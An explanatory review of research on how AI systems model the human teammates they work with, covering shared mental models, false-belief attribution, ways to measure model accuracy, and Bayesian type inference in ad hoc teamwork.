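# Can AI teammates build accurate models of the humans they work alongside?

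## What it means for an AI to have a model of a teammate

People who work together form expectations about one another. An AI system that shares a task with a person can similarly use what the person does and says to estimate what they will do next, what they want, what they believe and how good they are at the job. Researchers call the knowledge behind these estimates a model of the teammate. Psychologists who study teams, developmental psychologists who study how children understand other minds, and engineers who train game-playing agents have all worked on this idea, mostly separately and using different terms.

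To coordinate with a person, an AI has to predict what that person will do, which may not be what the best plan requires. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. In one situation, a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces another pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the AI serves the soup, but the person looks about to pick up a dish. If the AI expects the person to follow the best plan, it goes for a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

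An AI working with a human cook could be wrong about four things: the person's next action, goal, beliefs and skill. The next action might be to pick up a dish or an onion. The goal behind it can be unclear, since someone who reaches for a dish may want to serve the soup or pass the dish across the counter. The person may also believe the other pot is already full, and so see no reason to fetch an onion. Skill can vary by task, and a cook who is quick with onions may be slow at serving. An AI can get one of these right and miss the others. If it has watched someone take a dish twenty times, it can predict the twenty-first without knowing why they do it, but the prediction will fail when the person notices that the pot is short of onions.

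Three terms from machine learning help explain why such mistakes are so common. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. With a *shared reward*, all players receive the same score for the same event, so in this kitchen each delivered soup earns both cooks 20 points. In *self-play*, an agent practises only with copies of itself. Self-play helped produce agents that compete with human experts at Go and Dota, but Carroll and colleagues use two toy games to show why that success need not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the AI plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI relies on its partner's best move and expects 8 points, but the human picks the other branch and both get 1, the worst result available. An agent trained only through self-play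 in effect models every partner as a copy of itself, and people behave differently.

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI that works alongside people a "teammate". The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a human-AI team broadly, as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Its committee adds that team members depend on one another and act with some autonomy, which excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objection the committee discusses, would drop the metaphor because it may mislead users about what they are getting. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) argues that the published definitions still give no clear way to tell a teammate from a tool. This dispute matters little to the question of accuracy, since a system can be right or wrong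 about the person it works with whatever it is called. The committee's comparison with search dogs and drones is more useful. Both can belong to a disaster response team without searching the way a human would, and an AI might likewise predict people by methods quite unlike a person's.

### Knowing the task and knowing the team

A *mental model* is the knowledge and assumptions about a task, a tool or another person that someone uses to explain and predict what happens. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird made the term popular in the early 1980s. Mental models are simplifications, and useful ones can be quite wrong. A review by Andrews and colleagues (2022), *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, repeats the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of people who press "clear" on a calculator many more times than they need to, a habit that always works even though it rests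 on a false theory of how the calculator works.

The review also distinguishes a model from an understanding of the current situation. A model lasts and can be used to make predictions about new situations. For example, "She is walking towards the dishes" describes what is happening in the kitchen now, while "She serves a soup as soon as it is ready" is part of a model and can still help predict what she does tomorrow. Studies often blur the two because the easiest way to find out what somebody knows in general is to ask what they think is about to happen.

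Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, applied the idea to teams. Psychologists wanted to explain how expert crews coordinate so smoothly with so little talk. The proposed answer was that the members hold knowledge which gives each of them accurate expectations about the task, and which lets them coordinate and adapt to the demands of the job and of one another. A *shared mental model*, then, consists of compatible mental models of the task and the team among the team's members. The chapter distinguishes as many as four models in each person's head:

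- the task: what the team has to do, and what might go wrong
- the equipment: how the technical systems work
- the team: what one's teammates are like, including their habits and beliefs
- the interaction: who has which role, and who tells what to whom

Later authors often reduce the four to knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team. In the kitchen, knowing the recipe is task knowledge, and knowing the partner's fondness for dishes is team knowledge.

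People can understand the task well and their team poorly, or the reverse, so it makes sense to measure the two separately. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) measured both in 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a combat flight simulator on a personal computer. Pairs who agreed more about the task tended to perform better, as did pairs who agreed more about the team. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies of 1,511 groups and found a positive relation between shared models and performance, however researchers had measured the models. It is harder to establish whether shared models cause better performance. Working well together also gives people a chance to learn how their teammates think, so good performance probably contributes to shared models too.

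Teammates do not need identical knowledge, which would defeat the purpose of a team of specialists. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot does not need to understand the radar in detail, but does need to know when crucial flight information is missing from the officer's scope in order to supply it. The paper also describes a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in which each man took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. Crews whose members scored better also got better ratings for their work.

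*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to AI agents. In this account, people and agents may know different things, and may even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. The AI therefore doesn't need to know everything its teammate knows, but it does need some idea of what the teammate knows and is missing.

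### Attributing beliefs that are false

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and use these to explain or predict their behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to make predictions.

The standard illustration comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted an earlier puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. In Leslie's (2000) version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she wants the marble and believes it is still there. To predict this, an observer must take into account both her desire and her false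 belief. An observer who assumes that Sally knows what the observer knows will say she will look in the box. Children can solve the puzzle by about the age of four (Leslie, 1994). Researchers now also give written versions of such stories to language models.

Suppose a firefighter climbs a clear stairwell, and a minute later debris blocks it behind them without their noticing. A drone films the collapse. If the drone's software predicts the firefighter's route only from the state of the building, it will predict a detour and send no warning. Software that also tracks what the firefighter has seen will predict that they will walk back into the blocked stairwell, and it can warn them. Even a perfect map of the building would not be enough to make this prediction. Scoring the AI's model of the firefighter therefore means comparing it with what the firefighter believes, including any mistakes,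 which requires a different measurement from checking the map.

### Whose model, and of whom

In a team of one person and one AI, the person has a model of what the AI can do, when it fails, and what it will do if left alone. The AI may also have a model of the person. Much research on "mental models" and AI concerns the person's model. The literature behind the workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) includes work on how people imagine recommender systems and chatbots, and one study in which people drew the environment around a voice assistant. Explainable AI, which tries to make systems understandable to their users, also concerns the person's model of the AI. Lindley and colleagues remark that it is often one-sided, in that the person learns about the AI while the AI keeps no model of the person.

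People's understanding of an AI teammate does not show whether the AI has an accurate model of them. For example, a driver may understand a navigation system perfectly while the system has no record that the driver hates motorways.

### Models that people can read, and models buried in a network

An *explicit* model stores its claims about a person in a form that someone can inspect, such as a list of possible goals with a probability for each, or a set of logical rules. In an example of such rules from Andrews and colleagues, if Bob pockets some money while Alice is able to see him, the system infers that she knows he has it. Systems built this way had some success at predicting what users would do, but they broke easily and did not scale. A major advantage is that the person described could, with access, read the entries and point out mistakes.

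An *implicit* model is information inside a trained network that shapes the agent's actions, though nobody wrote it down or labelled it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration. The researchers trained kitchen agents that had a simple memory alongside partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could choose which of these two jobs its partner worked on. Training rewarded the agent for cooking and delivering soup, and nothing in its design required it to keep track of partners.

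The researchers then tested whether the agent's memory held information about its partner. They trained a *probe*, a very simple classifier, to guess the partner's speed from the network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose as the agent worked with the partner. Agents that met the same variety of partners but could not assign the jobs stored far less about them, even less than agents trained with a single partner. Meeting varied partners was evidently not enough, and the information built up in agents that could use it to assign jobs.

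A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Here there is separate evidence that it does. Partners ended up spending more time on the job they were faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one of the opposite strengths, the agent switched the assignment and soup production recovered. In another experiment, the agents could not see their partners at all, yet those trained with varied partners still delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The researchers also interpret this as a sign of partner modelling, but output is weaker evidence than probing the network, since an agent might do well for other reasons.

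All these partners were programs. In the probe experiments, "skill" meant the number of time steps between actions, which is much simpler than skill in a person. The probes did not test for goals or beliefs.

Some designs fall in between. The agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) predicts the next state of the whole kitchen, given its own move. The researchers can infer which action the agent predicted for its partner by comparing the partner's predicted position with its current one. They use the accuracy of these predictions as a proxy for what the network has learned about its partner. This makes part of an implicit model checkable, but only for the next action.

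An AI can have a model of a teammate without understanding people as people do. When Lindley and colleagues write that an agent "understands" something about a team, they mean the representations it keeps and the actions it produces. "Model" can be read in the same limited sense.

### When one member of the team is an AI

Theories of shared mental models were originally about human teams. Andrews and colleagues reviewed how these theories apply when a machine joins the team, and the first difficulty they found is that machines tend to lack a team model. Nearly any AI has something like a task model, because it could not do its job without one, but an AI built for a specific task generally has no model of its team and makes no inferences about the people who use it. When engineers did add a team model, it tended to treat humans generically. Researchers usually trained learned team models on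 data they had collected in advance, often from many participants, so these models described people on average better than they described the AI's actual teammate.

Adaptation is also one-sided. Two people who work together adjust to each other, but a program with a fixed order of turns or a fixed vocabulary doesn't change. The person therefore has to learn the correct set of expectations and can't negotiate agreement between the two models.

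An AI may also learn things that its teammate does not know. The review describes a robot framework that estimates people's mental workload from their heart rate to see who needs help. It also raises the possibility of systems that model personality, or preferences the person is unaware of. Such knowledge is hard to call "shared" because only the AI has it, but it may still help the team.

It is also hard to find out what the AI's model contains. Psychologists can question people about their mental models, but Andrews and colleagues wrote that an AI cannot easily fill in a rating scale or sit for an interview. They knew of no study that had taken measurements from both the human and the AI in a team. They also found that nobody had yet quantitatively linked a human-AI shared mental model to better team performance. One group had claimed the first empirical support in 2020, but its experiment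 studied models shared among robots and never elicited the human's model.

Parts of this picture are out of date. Anyone can now ask a language model what its user wants and get a fluent answer, though that answer may not match the information that drives the model's behaviour. It is also no longer generally true that agents lack a team model. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, describe agents that encode a collaborator's preferences, infer intent and anticipate responses. Their paper is a theoretical commentary and does not establish how well agents do this. They also argue, contrary to the point about fixed behaviour, that updates, new developer instructions, extra tools and accumulated memory can all change what the "same" agent does from one session to the next, sometimes without the user noticing.

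Lou and colleagues add that modelling in both directions creates a loop. The agent acts on what it has inferred, the person responds, and the response becomes new evidence about the person. The loop can correct a mistake or preserve it. If an AI cook concludes early on that its partner is slow at serving, and always takes the dishes itself from then on, it will never see the partner serve again, so its estimate will remain based on the first few soups.

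## How the accuracy of such a model is measured

Suppose a person and an AI work together on a building site. A researcher asks each of them to judge whether the same ten statements are true or false, such as "the north gate is open" and "the crane can lift the new beams". They give the same answer to nine. The researcher then checks the site and finds that four of those nine answers are wrong.

*Similarity* is how far two mental models agree with each other, and *model accuracy* is how far a model agrees with the facts or with expert judgement. Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same ten statements true or false, and they agree on nine. Their similarity is 0.9. If five of the nine shared answers are correct, whichever of them is right about the tenth statement has an accuracy of 0.6, and the other has 0.5.

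Neither figure measures whether the AI knows what the person believes, so the researcher also has to ask the AI how its teammate marked each statement. *Attribution accuracy* is the share of these guesses that match the person's own answers, whether or not those answers are true. In this case it could be anything from 0 to 1. An AI that wrongly assumes the person missed this morning's briefing might get most of the guesses wrong, while one that keeps no model of the person and assumes everybody shares its beliefs will score 0.9.

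That shortcut fails as soon as the AI knows more than the person. Suppose the person had the six correct answers, and an engineer now corrects the AI's records so that it has all ten right. The AI's model accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1.0, but its similarity to the person falls to 0.6. If the AI still assumes the person shares its beliefs, its attribution accuracy also falls to 0.6. Its four mistakes are about the person's four false beliefs, which a good teammate would warn them about. A fair test of attribution therefore needs plenty of statements on which the person and the AI disagree, which is why Sally has to be out of the room when Ann moves the marble.

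Researchers on human teams have mostly measured how similar members' models are, and some think similarity should be the only measure. Jonker and colleagues (2010), discussed in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, define a shared model purely by whether two members answer questions the same way. Agreement is enough for conventions, such as passing on the right in a corridor, where either side would work if everyone chose it. But two teammates can agree on how much a crane can lift and both be wrong. Saner (2009) argues that a measure of shared awareness needs both similarity and individual accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for comparison, which may be an ideal model of the system, if anybody can work one out, or the answers of a trained expert, who may be wrong.

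### Scores for people with different jobs

A person and an AI usually do different work, so neither needs to know everything. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of an invented pilot and navigator who take a ten-question multiple-choice test. The pilot gets four right and the navigator six, for a team average of 50%. But if five questions concern the pilot's job and five the navigator's, it makes more sense to measure how well each knows their own job and how well each knows the other's. The researcher can also count the questions that at least one of them answered correctly. Here that is six, so neither could answer the other four, which the average doesn't show.

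Measuring how well someone knows a teammate's job doesn't show how well they know the teammate. In this older literature, the closest measure to attribution accuracy is one that Jenkins and Rentsch proposed in 1995. As Cooke and colleagues describe it, one member rates how important various things are to another, who rates the same things for themselves, and the researcher adds up the differences. If you rate the importance of speed to me at 6 and I rate it at 4, that adds 2 to the total. A total of zero means your ratings match mine exactly. Jenkins and Rentsch found that this score predicted team effectiveness better than similarity did. This is only one early result, but it suggests that the usual practice of measuring similarity has missed something important.

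### Methods made for human teams

All of these scores compare answers, which psychologists get in several ways. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* (Evans, Evans and Lingard, 2025) separates direct methods, which collect what each member thinks, from indirect methods, which infer it from behaviour or general impressions. Most of the tools it found in healthcare were indirect, and observers or team members filled them in after the task.

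**Relatedness ratings.** The researcher picks terms that matter to the task and asks each team member how closely every pair is related. The number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five terms to 190 for twenty. A program called Pathfinder then turns each person's ratings into a network, keeping a link between two terms only if no chain of other terms connects them more closely. The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links across both. In Cooke and colleagues' example, the pilot and navigator rate terms such as "route", "weather" and "take-off". Their networks share two of nine links, for a score of 0.22. The probability of getting that value by chance is 30%, so it is little evidence of any similarity. To measure accuracy rather than similarity between members, the researcher compares each member's network with an expert's.

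Boredom doesn't stop a language model from rating hundreds of pairs of terms, such as "weather" and "route". The method doesn't work for an agent that has learned to play a game without using words, because the agent has no such terms to rate. Even a language model's ratings may not match the associations it uses when it works with a person.

In **concept mapping**, people arrange a prepared set of concepts themselves, often as a sequence of actions, and the researcher scores how much the maps overlap or how closely they match an expert's. This captures the order of steps in a job better than pairwise ratings do. Researchers can also build a *cognitive map* from what people say in their own words, which avoids suggesting concepts to them but takes a lot of work to code. An AI system built on an explicit database of facts and rules can export its map. A language model can write one on request,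 though it is again unclear whether the model uses the map.

In **card sorting**, team members sort cards into groups. In one study that Evans and colleagues describe, surgical teams sorted 20 tasks, such as inserting a catheter and closing the incision, by who should do each one and when. Researchers can then calculate how much the members' answers differ from one another or from an expert's. The method seems especially suitable for human-AI teams because planning software already has to assign and order tasks, so researchers can compare its plan directly with the person's sort. The comparison shows whether both expect the same person to do each task, a part of the team model that many other measures miss.

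The most convenient method is a questionnaire of perceived sharedness, which asks people whether they think they understand things the same way. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reduced more than 300 questionnaire items from earlier studies to 20. Each item completes the sentence "Team members have a similar understanding about…", and people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four items cover each of five topics: equipment, how to carry out the work, how to interact, teammates' knowledge and abilities, and timing. The researcher averages the answers for each team.

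The scale takes a few minutes and works for almost any team because it doesn't depend on a particular task. But its questions have no right or wrong answers. The person and the AI on the building site could both give themselves a 7 while sharing four false beliefs, and two people who misread each other completely could also give themselves a 7. Van Rensburg and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false sharedness.

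Their own data give another reason for caution. In a sample of 340 people from 100 teams, they checked how much of the variation in answers came from which team a person belonged to. It was 27% for the scale as a whole, but only 10% for the four items on teammates' knowledge, skills, strengths and weaknesses, the lowest of the five groups of items. Those four items are the ones most closely related to having a model of a teammate. Members of the same team mostly gave similar answers to them, but answers also differed little between teams, so they are of little use for telling which teams think they know each other better.

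A language model can now take this test by choosing a number from 1 to 7, but the rating seems to be of little use. The AI would be rating its own confidence that it understands its user, and the questionnaire offers no way to check that confidence against the user.

One way to measure accuracy is to pause the task and ask team members questions. The best-known version is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in which the researcher freezes a simulation, questions each member in private and then restarts it. Trauma teams have had to answer "Who is the team leader at this point?" and say what equipment they might need in the next few minutes. Each answer is marked right or wrong, and researchers can combine the answers into a team score in different ways. *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care* (Coolen, Draaisma and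 Loeffen, 2019) calculates how far members' answers overlap. It notes that other studies add up the individual scores instead, which gives credit for knowledge that only one member has.

This is probably the best of the five methods for an AI. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concluded that direct, objective questions about the task and team were likely to suit both human and AI teammates. Researchers can also often save a copy of an AI's state and question the copy while the original carries on undisturbed, which they can't do with a person. Pausing can also measure attribution accuracy directly. During the pause, the researcher asks the person where the fire extinguisher is, and asks the AI where the person thinks it is. If the extinguisher has moved since the person last saw it, the AI can't answer correctly just by looking at the room.

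### How the choice of method changes the result

These methods don't all measure the same thing. The meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus shows how much the choice of method matters in human teams. They started with 225 studies and kept the 23 that measured similarity between members and related it to team process, team performance, or both. Team process means the things members do together, such as coordinating, planning and helping one another. The table gives correlations corrected for unreliable measurement, with the number of samples in brackets.

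| How researchers got at the models | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All methods together | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps and card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Cognitive maps from people's own words | one study only | 0.56 (2) |

The overall correlation with performance is moderate, at 0.33, so differences in similarity account for about 11% of the differences in performance. Unpublished studies that found no effect are unlikely to explain this correlation, since DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that it would take 106 such studies to reduce it to 0.05.

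Relatedness ratings predicted team process, meaning how well members worked together, but questionnaires did not. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus attribute this difference to what the methods record. Relatedness ratings, maps and card sorts record the structure of a person's knowledge, or how it fits together, while a questionnaire records only content, such as how much the person endorses each item. The researchers conclude that structure predicts both process and performance, while content alone predicts only performance.

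That may be right, but there is little evidence for it. The questionnaire figure of −0.05 is an average of five samples whose results varied widely, with true correlations estimated to range from −0.52 to 0.43. Some questionnaires may have worked well and others badly for reasons unrelated to structure. The figure of 0.56 for cognitive maps comes from only 47 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods.

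The meta-analysis supports the idea that people who think alike work well together, but it can't show that an AI would be a better teammate if it knew what a person believed. It left out studies of accuracy that did not compare team members with each other, and it has no measure of attribution.

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that the results of studies on how people understand AI are hard to compare because the studies still use interviews, prediction tests, drawings and card sorts, each with different assumptions about what a mental model is.

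### Scoring an AI's predictions

Researchers can test an AI's model of a person through its predictions, without examining the model itself. They record what the AI predicts the person will do, then compare that with what the person does. Beliefs and goals can't be observed this way, so someone has to supply the correct answers. Researchers usually ask the person, using the methods above, but they may also compare the AI's answers with those of human observers. In ALMANAC, a project on shared work, each action is annotated individually.

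The simplest score is the *hit rate*, the share of predictions that turn out to be correct. It means little without the *base rate*, which is how often each outcome happens anyway. Suppose a person who leaves the site office turns left 80% of the time. An AI that always predicts "left" will be right 80% of the time without observing the person at all. If another AI has a hit rate of 82% for the same person, it has improved on the base rate by two points. High base rates are common in shared tasks because people do a lot of waiting and repeating, so an AI that predicts "she will carry on with what she is doing" will often have a high hit rate.

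The hit rate also ignores how confident the AI was. *Cross-entropy* takes this into account. For each event, the researcher takes the probability that the AI gave to what actually happened, takes the natural logarithm and removes the minus sign, then averages the results over all events:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(what the person did)

Here N is the number of events. The score is measured in *nats*, and lower is better. An AI that assigned probability 1 to every event that happened would score 0. The penalty for a mistake grows steeply with confidence. It is 1.61 nats for assigning a probability of 20% to an event that happens, and 4.61 nats for assigning 1%.

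Now compare two AIs that both always predict "left". One gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.99. Both have a hit rate of 80%, but their cross-entropies differ:

- with 0.8: (0.8 × 0.22) + (0.2 × 1.61) ≈ 0.50 nats
- with 0.99: (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 4.61) ≈ 0.93 nats

An AI that always gave each direction 50% would score 0.69. The second AI scores worse than that, although it is right four times out of five. This seems fair if decisions depend on the AI's confidence. For example, an AI that is 99% sure the person will go left may send a vehicle down the road to the right, and it will be wrong one time in five.

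The first AI has the best score possible for a forecaster that always gives the same probability, but it has learned only a fact about the person's habits. It makes the same forecast whether they are carrying a ladder, looking at the right-hand door or answering a call from the left.

Suppose a third AI detects whether the person is carrying tools. Out of 100 trips, they carry tools on 60 and turn left on 57 of those. On the other 40, they turn left 23 times. The AI gives "left" a probability of 0.95 when it detects tools and 0.575 when it doesn't. "Left" is still the likelier direction every time, so the AI's hit rate is still 80%. Its cross-entropy is about 0.39 nats, compared with 0.50 for a forecast that always gives "left" its base rate of 80%, but the hit rate doesn't reflect this improvement. A study that reports cross-entropy should also report the score of the base-rate forecast,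 because the difference between the two shows what the AI has learned beyond the person's general habits.

Counting rare cases separately also helps. If right turns are rare, an AI that always predicts "left" can score well overall while missing every right turn. In many jobs the unusual action is the one that matters, such as a person walking towards a moving crane.

The same two checks apply to beliefs. The equivalent of a base rate is the score of an AI that assumes the person shares its beliefs. On the building site, that score was 0.9 before the engineer corrected the records. An AI that gives a 60% chance that the person thinks the gate is open is more useful than one that just answers "open", because it can use that probability to decide when asking is worthwhile.

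### Where these measures go wrong

Reports that people make afterwards are the easiest to collect but among the least reliable. Observers who rate a team's shared understanding at the end often base their ratings on whether the team did well. They may also mistake silence for confusion, although a team whose members understand each other may have little need to talk. Evans and colleagues describe a study of emergency medicine teams by Rosenman and colleagues (2018) in which, after the same simulated cases, members answered specific questions about the next steps in treatment and rated how well the team had understood the situation. The two measures were positively correlated, but only the measure based on specific questions predicted clinical performance.

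A language model's prediction of its partner's action counts only if the researcher recorded it before the partner acted. If the researcher waits until the end of the session to ask what the model had expected, the model's input may already include what the partner did, so its answer could reflect hindsight.

Pausing to ask avoids hindsight, but the question can direct people's attention and may change what happens next. On the building site, "Is the north gate open?" may send the person off to look, which would correct the false belief the researcher wanted to study. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* makes a similar point, that asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more suspicious of it. Even frequent pauses miss what changes between them.

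It is unclear how serious this problem is. Evans and colleagues found no evidence that pauses make simulation training less realistic, and two studies of healthcare teams reported no ill effects. But even if the simulation stays realistic, a question can lead someone to correct a mistake. A sensible precaution is to leave some teams uninterrupted and see whether they behave differently. Researchers can also ask about many things that don't matter, so that the important question doesn't stand out.

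The third weakness is that some studies skip measurement and treat a good team score as proof of understanding. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* found that many experiments on shared mental models never measured one. One experiment assumed that team members had a shared model of the task because they had shared displays. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, reviewed more than 150 measures of teamwork and put performance in a separate category, as a result of teamwork rather than a part of it.

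A team can score well without the AI understanding its human teammate, because the task is easy, one member is very good, or the person has learned to work around the AI. In games, this gap between scores and understanding can be hard to spot. A team can also score badly even though one member knows what is coming. Cooke and colleagues imagine a co-pilot who knows about a threat ahead but keeps quiet out of deference to the pilot, so the crew flies into it. Similarly, an AI might have an excellent model of its teammate but no means of acting on it.

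Team scores become more useful when researchers set the quality of the model themselves and keep the rest of the task the same, because a change in performance can then be evidence about the model. Such control is difficult with people but fairly easy with software. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, separately varied how correct the models of the task were and how complete the models of the team were.

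## Inferring a teammate's goals, habits and skill from actions

An AI that starts work with somebody new usually has to build its model of them from what they do, because it has no interview or test result to use. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gave this problem its standard form. Its example is a bicycle accident in a park in a foreign country. Several passers-by run to help, and they need to divide up the tasks of calling an ambulance, checking the victim's breathing and looking for a doctor. They all want the same thing, but they have never met, they don't all speak the same language, and they don't know who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast.

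### The ad hoc teamwork problem

*Ad hoc teamwork* means working with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement on how to coordinate. Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build a single agent that could do this. The programmers control only that agent. They don't know in advance who its teammates will be, and they can't assign roles, set up signals or train the team together before work starts.

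The teammates may be people or old software that nobody can change, so the agent has to work with them as they are, but it can still influence them. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among slot machines. The teacher knows what each machine pays on average, while the learner picks whichever has paid best so far. The teacher can't explain anything, but it may be worth playing a worse machine once so that the learner sees the result.

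In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) also assume that everyone shares a common objective. Teammates may have their own goals as long as these don't conflict with the joint task. They call the special case where all players always receive identical rewards *zero-shot coordination*. The agent may also start with preconceptions about its teammates. An AI can use what it learned from earlier partners, much as a footballer in a pick-up game can guess that a fast stranger will make a good striker.

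Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two such agents. The tester takes a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with the first agent and records the score, then does the same with the second agent. After many tasks and teams, the agent with the higher total counts as the better teammate. The test measures results, so an agent could win while knowing very little about its teammates. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that must cooperate through ordinary conversation, to test whether they have learned ad hoc teamwork without specific training.

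### Type-based inference, step by step

People can behave in too many ways for an agent to tell them all apart in a few minutes of shared work. The agent therefore usually starts with a short list of *teammate types*, which are hypothesised behaviour patterns that could explain what a partner does. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a program that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the partner might take next. An expert can write the types by hand, or software can extract them from records of past behaviour. One project described by Mirsky and colleagues took its types from programs that many students had submitted for an assignment.

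Suppose an AI in the soup kitchen considers two types of partner. A "cook" picks up an onion with probability 0.9 and a dish with probability 0.1. A "server" picks up an onion with probability 0.3 and a dish with probability 0.7. The AI needs a *prior*, the probability it gives each type before it sees the partner act. It has no reason to favour either type, so it gives each 0.5.

The partner then picks up an onion. The probability of that action under a given type is called the *likelihood*, here 0.9 for a cook and 0.3 for a server. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the prior:

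P(cook | onion) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The result becomes the new prior, and the AI repeats the calculation for each action. A second onion raises the probability of "cook" to 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90. If the partner then picks up a dish, that probability falls to 0.09 / 0.16, or about 0.56. The dish nearly cancels the effect of the two onions because a server is seven times as likely as a cook to take a dish, whereas a cook is only three times as likely as a server to take an onion.

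The AI still has to decide what to do. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given the current belief. Suppose the pair will deliver three soups in the next few minutes if the AI takes the job its partner leaves free, two if both fetch onions, and only one if both stand around waiting to serve. The AI weights these outcomes by the probability of each type:

| What the partner has picked up | Probability of "cook" | Probability of an onion next | Expected soups if the AI serves | Expected soups if the AI fetches onions |
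|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| One onion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Two onions | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.80 | 2.10 |
| Two onions and a dish | 0.56 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 2.44 |

The AI starts by fetching onions, switches to serving after its partner's first onion, and goes back to onions after the dish. It goes back because two servers would do so badly together that serving isn't worth the risk, even though its partner is still more likely to be a cook and a cook's best partner is a server. An AI that acted only on the most likely type would wrongly keep serving.

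The full method of Albrecht and colleagues looks further ahead, working through possible sequences of moves and how each one would change the AI's beliefs. The AI may therefore choose an action partly because the partner's reaction will be informative. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so practical systems usually examine only a sample.

### Where the inference breaks down

Albrecht and colleagues show that the method's predictions will eventually become as accurate as desired if the partner's true type is on the list, the prior doesn't rule that type out, and the partner never changes type. Real people will often violate the first and third conditions. Even when all three hold, the AI may predict its partner perfectly without ever learning which type it is working with.

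**Different goals can produce the same action.** In one of the paper's examples, a partner cooperates for as long as you do. If you don't cooperate, one type of partner has a 10% chance of refusing to cooperate ever again, and another type has a 50% chance. An AI that always cooperates will predict either type correctly every time but learn nothing about how forgiving its partner is. Similarly, the person in the kitchen might reach for a dish either to serve the soup or to pass the dish across the counter. If both goals make the action equally likely, the likelihoods cancel out in Bayes' rule and the AI's belief doesn't change. To learn the goal, the AI needs a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions, or it could ask.

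**People change** as they learn, get tired or decide to try the other job. The standard calculation multiplies the likelihoods of all past actions, so old evidence counts as much as new. After twenty onions in a row, the odds in favour of "cook" are about 3.5 billion to one. If the person then switches to serving, the AI must see twelve dishes in a row before "server" becomes the likelier type. Types that allow no exceptions are worse. If one type always takes onions and the other always takes dishes, a partner who has done both has zero probability under both types, and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

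Albrecht and colleagues study one remedy, which is to add the likelihoods instead of multiplying them. This handles partners who switch types, but it can give wrong probabilities for partners who never switch. Suppose someone always takes onions, and the AI considers two types of partner, "always onions" and "onions half the time". With multiplication, the probability of "always onions" approaches 1, but with addition it settles at only two-thirds.

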